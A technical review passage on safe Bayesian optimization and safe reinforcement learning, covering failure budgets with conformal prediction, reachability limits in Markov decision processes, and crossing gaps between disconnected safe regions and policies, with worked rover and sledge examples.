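*Constrained Bayesian Optimization under Partial Observations* (Wang and Li, 2024) explains why a search using expected improvement with constraints may still stay near known safe regions. If failures return no measurements, only successful tests update the expected improvement, and the probability of safety is highest near earlier successes. Where the constraint may be close to its limit, Wang and Li's method multiplies that probability by up to 2 and caps the result at 1. For example, a distant input with a 50% chance of being safe can receive a weight of 0.84 instead of 0.5.

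The search provably converges to the best safe input anywhere in the domain as the number of tests grows without limit. The proof assumes that failed tests return measurements and that the kernel has the no-empty-ball property, as Matérn kernels do. It does not bound the number of failures.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes CONFIG, which also guarantees a global optimum. CONFIG judges safety by the upper confidence bound instead of the lower one, so it can test any input that the data have not yet shown to be probably unsafe.

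Two papers from 2026 extend crash feedback to new settings. *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* adds it to tuning by human preference, in which a person compares trials instead of scoring them. *SLO-Guard* uses crashes to guide the tuning of servers that run language models, where a crash wastes time but is unlikely to damage hardware.

### A controlled failure rate

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023) point out in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* that earlier methods with a failure budget gave no formal guarantee. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, guarantees for any safety function that at most a chosen fraction α of the tests will fail. It uses *online conformal prediction*, which widens or narrows a model's uncertainty intervals based on its past errors.

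The learner keeps a running score A. After each test, it updates the score by

new A = A + λ(F − a)

where F is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, λ is a step size, and a is an internal target slightly below α. The score then sets √β, the number of standard deviations in the certification rule:

√β = Φ⁻¹((A + 1)/2) for A between 0 and 1

When A is 0 or less, √β is zero. When A reaches 1, √β becomes infinite and the learner is allowed to test only the safe seed.

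#### Why the guarantee holds

A failure can occur only while A is below 1, and it raises A by λ(1 − a). The score therefore always stays below 1 + λ(1 − a). After n tests that started from a score of A₁, the number of failures is an + (A − A₁)/λ. Inserting the upper limit for A shows that this number is at most αn if

a = (αn − 1 − (1 − A₁)/λ) / (n − 1)

The proof uses no property of the safety function, but it requires a > 0, so the failure allowance αn must be greater than 1 + (1 − A₁)/λ. It also requires a truly safe seed that the learner can retest at any time.

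The learner meets the guarantee by counting failures and returning to the seed, whether or not its model is accurate. If the model is poor, the learner may therefore spend most of its tests repeating the seed.

For example, suppose α = 0.3, n = 50, λ = 2 and A₁ = 0, which gives a = 0.276. If the first test fails, the score rises to 1.45 and the learner repeats the seed. If the next tests succeed, √β is 1.6 for one test, 0.45 for the next, and then returns to zero.

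#### How it can cross a gap

When √β is zero, the learner may test any input whose predicted mean is at least the threshold T. Suppose the learner has made only one measurement in the feedback loop, the safe value at a gain of 2. With T = 0 and a squared-exponential kernel, the predicted mean is slightly positive everywhere, so the learner may test a gain of −2, and it may also test the unstable gain of 0.

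The corollary by Li and colleagues, which rules out certifying distant inputs as safe, no longer applies because it requires a positive √β when the threshold is zero. SAFE-BOCP can therefore cross a wide gap, but under the model, a distant input has only about a 50% chance of being safe.

#### Experiments with SAFE-BOCP

Zhang and colleagues first tested SAFE-BOCP on a function of one variable, using a length scale three times too long. Over 50 tests, SAFE-BOCP kept its failure rate within the limit of α = 0.3 and reached 97.5% of the optimal value by test 20. SafeOpt, which is designed never to fail, had a failure rate above 30% for much of the run. In another comparison, with 20 tests, a correct kernel and a large enough norm bound, SafeOpt made no unsafe tests and reached about 83% of the optimum. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5% with α = 0.1, so allowing some failures improved the result only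 slightly in that case.

They also used the method to recommend films, counting a rating below 4 out of 5 as a failure, and to tune the temperature and acidity of a simulated chemical reactor. It stayed within its failure limits in both cases. None of the experiments counted how many safe regions the learner entered.

The reactor measurements were noisy, so a failed test could look safe. The algorithm therefore counts a test as a failure unless its reading clears the threshold by a margin. For 25 tests with Gaussian noise and a 90% guarantee, this margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise.

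#### Comparing a new treatment with the usual one

*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, from July 2026, adapts the method to trials in which a failure means that a patient does clearly worse than they would have on the standard treatment. A doctor can't observe this because each patient receives only one treatment. The method uses earlier patients' results to calculate an upper bound on how well the standard treatment would have worked, and compares the new treatment's result with that bound. Since the bound may be wrong, the method lowers its target failure rate. The standard treatment serves as the seed.

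The paper's example is a blood-pressure trial with a 1% failure limit. With λ = 2 and A₁ = 0, *a* would be positive under the original guarantee only if the trial had more than 150 patients. The limit applies to the trial as a whole, so it does not cap the risk to any one patient.

### How a budget differs from a high probability of safety

Methods that guarantee safety with high probability also carry some risk. SafeOpt's guarantee with δ = 0.1 allows a 10% chance of at least one unsafe test during the run, and it does not limit the number of unsafe tests once one occurs.

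A failure budget differs from a per-test risk limit mainly in letting the learner concentrate its risk in a few tests. A rule with √β = 2 limits the risk of each test to 2.3%, so 100 tests may produce up to 2.3 failures on average. A learner with a budget could instead run 96 tests on inputs it knows to be safe and 4 on distant inputs that each have a 50% chance of being safe, which gives 2 failures on average. If the four outcomes are independent, the learner also has a 94% chance of finding at least one safe input across the gap. The per-test limit would forbid all four tests.

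### When failures are acceptable

Marco and colleagues give the example of an industrial drill, where a few bad settings may break drill bits but the search may find a way to drill faster. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how bad a failure is. In a blind search, the expected number of failures is (1 − v)/v times the probability of success, whatever the budget, where v is the fraction of unexplored inputs that are safe. If v is 10%, finding a new region must be worth at least nine failures for the search to be worthwhile. The new region may also contain nothing better than the first.

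This calculation assumes that all failures are about equally severe. A failure budget counts a robot's stumble the same as a fall that destroys the robot. If one failure in 20 destroys the robot, a learner that uses up a budget of 10 failures has a 40% chance of destroying it. When a failure could injure someone, as with a self-driving car, even a budget of one may be too large. A limit on the failure rate has the same weakness, and it allows more failures in a longer run.

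The experimenter can set two thresholds. The learner may violate the stricter one a limited number of times but must never violate the lower one, which marks serious damage. It would then need a safety certificate for the lower threshold before every test. If q falls below that threshold inside the gap, the limits on single-task learners apply again, and a budget for mild failures does not get the learner across.

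## Safe reinforcement learning: disconnected policies and states that must be crossed

Every method described so far lets the learner choose any input for its next test, so an engineer who learns that a distant gain is safe can set it directly. A rover that learns of safe ground beyond a ridge still has to drive there, which it cannot do safely if every route is too steep.

### Choosing an input and travelling to a state

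*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extended SafeOpt to learners that must travel between tests. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (2019), by the same three researchers, uses the same kind of graph to describe problems with and without this constraint. Each possible test is a node, and an edge runs from x to x′ if the learner may test x′ immediately after x. For an engineer tuning a controller, every node has an edge to every other. For a rover, the nodes are places and the edges are the moves it can make.

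Source data can show that a distant state is safe, but it cannot create a safe route there. A simulator that shows safe ground beyond a ridge therefore doesn't give the rover a way to reach it. A backup controller helps only if it can stop the rover before harm occurs, so it cannot get the rover across ground that causes damage on contact. A failure budget helps if the rover survives the crossing, although every unsafe step may count as a failure. If none of these methods works, someone has to change which transitions are possible, for example by carrying the rover over the ridge.

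Reinforcement learning involves both kinds of gap, because the agent moves through states and also chooses a policy for acting in them. If every episode starts from the same place, the agent can choose any policy for the next episode, just as an engineer can choose any gain. It then needs only evidence that a distant policy is safe to try it.

### Safe, reachable and able to return

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes an agent whose next state depends only on its current state and action. The 2016 algorithm SafeMDP explores MDPs with finitely many states. Each action from a given state always leads to the same next state, and the agent knows in advance which state that is. It does not know the safety value q(s) of a state s until it measures that value.

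Let S be the set of states that the agent can already visit. SafeMDP adds a new state only if it meets three conditions:

- SafeOpt's Lipschitz rule certifies the state from what the agent knows about S.
- A single action leads to the state from somewhere in S.
- The agent can return from the state to S through certified states.

If R_safe(S), R_reach(S) and R_return(S) are the sets of states that meet these conditions, the enlarged set is

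R(S) = R_safe(S) ∩ R_reach(S) ∩ R_return(S)

Applying R repeatedly to the safe seed gives the largest set that SafeMDP can explore. Better information can enlarge R_safe, but R_reach depends only on how the agent moves.

In each round, the agent takes the shortest path through certified states to the most uncertain potential expander, defined as in SafeOpt, and takes a measurement there. Under SafeOpt's assumptions, Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent visits is safe and it covers the whole reachable set up to the chosen accuracy. Their limit on the number of measurements has the same form as SafeOpt's, but it does not count the moves between measurements, which are usually far more numerous.

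#### A walled-off area on a small grid

In a simple example, a rover moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right on a grid of five rows and seven columns. The five cells in column 4 are unsafe and the other 30 are safe. The rover can already visit the 15 cells in columns 1 to 3, and it has a perfect satellite survey showing which cells are safe.

| Condition | Cells that meet it |
|---|---|
| Certified as safe | Columns 1–3 and 5–7 (30 cells) |
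| At most one move from columns 1–3 | Columns 1–4 (20 cells) |
| Safe return to columns 1–3 | Columns 1–3 (15 cells) |
| All three | Columns 1–3 (15 cells) |

The set does not grow, and no further information could help, because the survey is already perfect. If the cells were controller settings instead of places, the engineer could test one in column 6 next.

Now suppose the middle cell of the wall is safe and forms a pass. The rover can add the pass, then the cell behind it, and after six expansions it has added all 16 new cells. But if the pass ends at a ledge that the rover can drive down but not up, the 15 cells beyond it are safe and reachable, but the rover cannot return from them. SafeMDP does not let the rover enter these cells, even though it could stay there indefinitely without harm.

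Whether two safe regions are disconnected also depends on the agent's moves. A robot that could jump two cells would get from column 3 to column 5 without touching the wall.

#### Tests on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a terrain model of a 120-by-70-metre area of Mars. The rover could not climb slopes steeper than 30 degrees, so they set a cautious limit of 25 degrees. Driving downhill always counted as safe. The area contained a crater that the rover could enter but not leave.

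SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations and stayed out of the crater. Without the return condition, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that ignored the safety condition drove into the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe climb. The researchers kept β constant and certified moves directly from the Gaussian process bounds, so the theorem does not cover these runs.

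GoOSE, the 2019 algorithm used for tuning in the wafer-positioning experiments, takes goals from a separate planner and measures only states that could help certify a path to the current goal. If the goal would be unreachable even under the most favourable safety values consistent with the data, GoOSE discards it and the planner proposes another. It therefore eventually discards a goal behind a solid wall. In 64 Mars scenarios, GoOSE needed about 30% as many measurements as SafeMDP to find its first safe path. Its guarantee still covers only the safely reachable set, so it reaches goals in that set faster but does not enlarge the set.

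In their tuning experiments, Turchetta and colleagues connected each setting only to its neighbours to save computing time. If source data had certified a distant region as safe, a reachability check on such a graph would still exclude it, even though the engineer could enter it directly.

#### When the agent may slip

*Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) extends GoOSE to agents whose actions have several possible outcomes with known probabilities, such as a rover that may skid. In the version for finitely many states, the agent may make a move only if the move has no chance of taking it outside the permitted states. The agent must also be certain to get back eventually, however often it slips.

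This can close a route that is open to a precise agent. Suppose that any move on the grid may slide the rover one cell to the side instead. From the one-cell pass, driving left or right could end in the wall, and driving up or down leads into it. The rover has no permissible move from the pass, so it again cannot reach the 15 cells beyond. For continuous states, Shinde and colleagues drop the return condition to save computation. The agent still avoids unsafe states but may get stuck.

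### The largest zone that exploration can attain

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead but not which states are safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) considers the opposite case, in which the agent knows the constraint but not exactly where its actions lead. The agent's model lists every next state that each action might produce.

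A *feasible zone* is a set of state–action pairs that the agent can use forever without violating the constraint. Every state in it must be safe, and every possible next state must also have an action in the zone. The definition does not require a way back to the start, so it would let the rover drive down the ledge, provided the model already shows that the rover can stay safe below.

The SEE method alternates between computing the largest feasible zone under the current model and using data from the whole zone to remove transitions from the model that the data or a Lipschitz bound on the dynamics rules out. Exploration has reached its limit when neither the zone nor the model changes any more.

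In a simulation of a mass pushed along a line, with the correct Lipschitz constant of 1.73, SEE took eight rounds to reach the entire zone that is feasible under the true dynamics. It still reached the whole zone with a constant of 1.90, but only about 1% of it with 2.00. On a simulated pendulum, SEE stopped at about 52% of the feasible zone. The rest may be impossible to certify from the available data, or SEE may have missed it because it only approximates the step that removes transitions.

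The largest feasible zone may have several disjoint parts. Yang, Zheng and Li expect SEE to fill the part that contains the start, but note that entering another part would require restarting there. Their set-up allows this because it assumes that an episode can begin in any state. An engineer can often arrange that on a test bench, but not for a rover on Mars. The restart is also safe only if the model already certifies a zone around the new starting state.

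### Gaps between safe policies

Suppose a sledge slides downhill towards a tree, and the agent can steer it but not stop it. Policies that pass the tree on the left or the right are safe, but any gradual change from one side to the other includes a policy that hits the tree, so the safe policies form separate components. Because each run starts at the top of the hill, the agent can switch sides between runs if it has evidence that the other side is safe. If the sledge could stop, the components would be connected through the policy of staying at the top.

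*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, from May 2026, describes SBSRL, an algorithm that gets such evidence by learning the system's dynamics. Each run provides information about every policy that would visit similar states and take similar actions there, however different its parameters are. SBSRL also measures the distance between policies by their actions, so the gains 2 and −2 in the feedback loop count as a single policy if both amplifiers are part of the controller.

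#### What counts as safe

Let J(π, f) be the expected total cost of an episode under policy π and dynamics f. In SBSRL, a policy is safe if J(π, f*) ≤ d, where f* is the true dynamics and d is a cost limit. This limits the average cost over episodes, so the cost of a single episode may exceed d.

A limit on total cost can also allow the rover to cross a physical wall. If each visit to an unsafe cell on the grid has a cost of 1 and the limit d is 2, the rover may cross the wall and come back in every episode. The wall blocks the rover only if the cost of crossing exceeds the limit, as it would if one unsafe cell could destroy the rover.

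#### How sampled models define the safe policies

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before the first episode, it draws M random dynamics models from a Gaussian process prior.
2. After each episode, it adjusts every model to lie within the confidence bounds that the data support.
3. It certifies a policy π if J(π, f_m) ≤ d − Δ for every sampled model f_m.
4. It runs the certified policy with the highest predicted reward, provided that the policy is likely to visit sufficiently uncertain states. If no certified policy meets this requirement, exploration ends and the algorithm returns the best certified policy.

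The safety proof needs only one of the M models to be within a small error ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The expected cost under that model then differs from the true cost by at most

Δ = ζ·√n·H²·c / w

where n is the number of state coordinates, H is the length of an episode, c is the highest cost of one step and w is the standard deviation of the noise. A policy that costs at most d − Δ under the close model therefore costs at most d in reality. The agent does not need to know which model is the close one, because every certified policy satisfies the limit under all of them.

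To contain a close model with probability at least 1 − δ, the sample must be large enough that

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ(ζ))))

Here B bounds the norm of the difference between the true dynamics and the prior mean. The term φ(ζ) grows as ζ shrinks, because a random function is less likely to come that close. If B²/2 + φ(ζ) is 5 and δ is 0.05, one state coordinate requires about 440 models and four require about 1.5 billion. With n = 4, H = 100, c = 1 and w = 0.1, keeping Δ at 0.25 requires an accuracy ζ of about a millionth. The researchers found far fewer models were enough in practice and used 30 or 5.

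#### Why near-optimality covers only one component

SBSRL's optimality theorem covers policies that are safe by a margin ξ, meaning J(π, f*) ≤ d − ξ, and that are connected to the initial safe policies by a continuous path along which this bound holds. If ξ is larger than ε + Δ, then after finitely many episodes SBSRL returns a policy whose reward is within ε of the best in this connected set.

The proof follows such a path. Suppose exploration has ended and some policy on the path is still uncertified. The path must then contain a certified policy and an uncertified one that are almost identical. The agent's uncertainty about the certified policy is low, because exploration would otherwise have continued. Its uncertainty about the uncertified policy is therefore almost as low, so the sampled models overestimate that policy's cost by little more than ε. Since the policy's true cost is at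 most d − ξ, its cost under every model is at most d − Δ. The algorithm would therefore have certified it, which contradicts the assumption.

No such path leads across a gap, and the agent may still be very uncertain about policies on the far side when exploration ends. The algorithm still allows those policies, because Step 3 compares any policy with the sampled models, whether or not it resembles earlier ones. If every model predicts that the sledge will pass safely on the right, the agent may steer right in its next run. SBSRL can therefore cross between separate components when the dynamics it has learned also hold on the other side, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

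#### How the margin splits or merges components

Replace the tree with a pile of tyres, so that a collision is costly but tolerable. Let θ be the steering angle in arbitrary units, with expected cost

J(θ) = 4 − 3θ² + θ⁴

Steering straight at the tyres costs 4, and steering too far to either side is costly because the sledge leaves the track. With a limit of d = 5, the margin determines the components:

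| Margin ξ | Policies with J(θ) ≤ 5 − ξ | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.82 to 1.82 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.78 to 1.78 | 1 |
| 2 | −1.62 to −0.62 and 0.62 to 1.62 | 2 |
| 3.5 | None | 0 |

If the initial policy steers at θ = 1.2, a margin of 2 limits the optimality guarantee to policies on that side. A margin below 1 extends the guarantee to both sides, because the policies in between also meet that margin.

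A smaller margin ξ requires more data and computation because ξ must exceed ε + Δ, so the algorithm has to learn the dynamics more precisely, use more sampled models, or both. As with SafeOpt, halving ε at least quadruples the bound on the length of the search. If hitting the tyres had a cost of 6 instead of 4, the policies in between would be unsafe and no margin could merge the components.

#### Experiments with SBSRL

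The researchers first tested SBSRL on two simulated tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. In five runs per task, it stayed within the cost limit throughout training and came close to the best possible reward. A version that checked only the average prediction exceeded the limit in both tasks. The theory does not cover the main runs, because they drew a fresh random prediction at each time step instead of following one sampled function for the whole episode.

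They also trained a real remote-controlled car to reach a goal behind a pile of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit allowed light contact. Five neural networks replaced the Gaussian process, so the theorems do not apply to this test. The algorithm started with 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe but poor policy, then learned for 75 episodes in each of three runs. It improved the reward and stayed within the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs.

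None of these experiments measured whether the safe policies formed separate components. All of them reset the system before each episode, which the researchers describe as difficult in practice. Without resets, a new policy has to start wherever the previous one stopped. A policy that is safe from the usual starting point may be unsafe from there, or the agent may have to cross dangerous states before it can use the policy.

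### Transferring a safe exploration policy

An agent can also bring a safe policy from another task. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, Yang, Simão and colleagues (2023) train a *guide* policy in a simulator or laboratory where unsafe actions are acceptable. The guide receives no task-specific reward and learns to visit new states while keeping its expected cost below a limit. In the target task, the guide collects the first data, and a *student* policy imitates it until the student can act safely by itself.

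Their safety theorem assumes that a mapping from target states to source states preserves expected costs and that the target's cost limit is no lower than the source's. Any policy that is safe in the source task is then safe in the target task, including policies from separate components. A guide for the sledge could learn in a simulator to pass on the right, even if all earlier runs on the real hill had passed on the left.

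The method can therefore join separate sets of safe policies in principle, but the paper's aim was to help the student learn faster without exceeding the cost limit. The method cannot get the student past a physical wall if crossing it would exceed that limit, because the crossing has the same cost in the source task. As with other source data, the guarantee fails if the simulator omits a danger on the far side.
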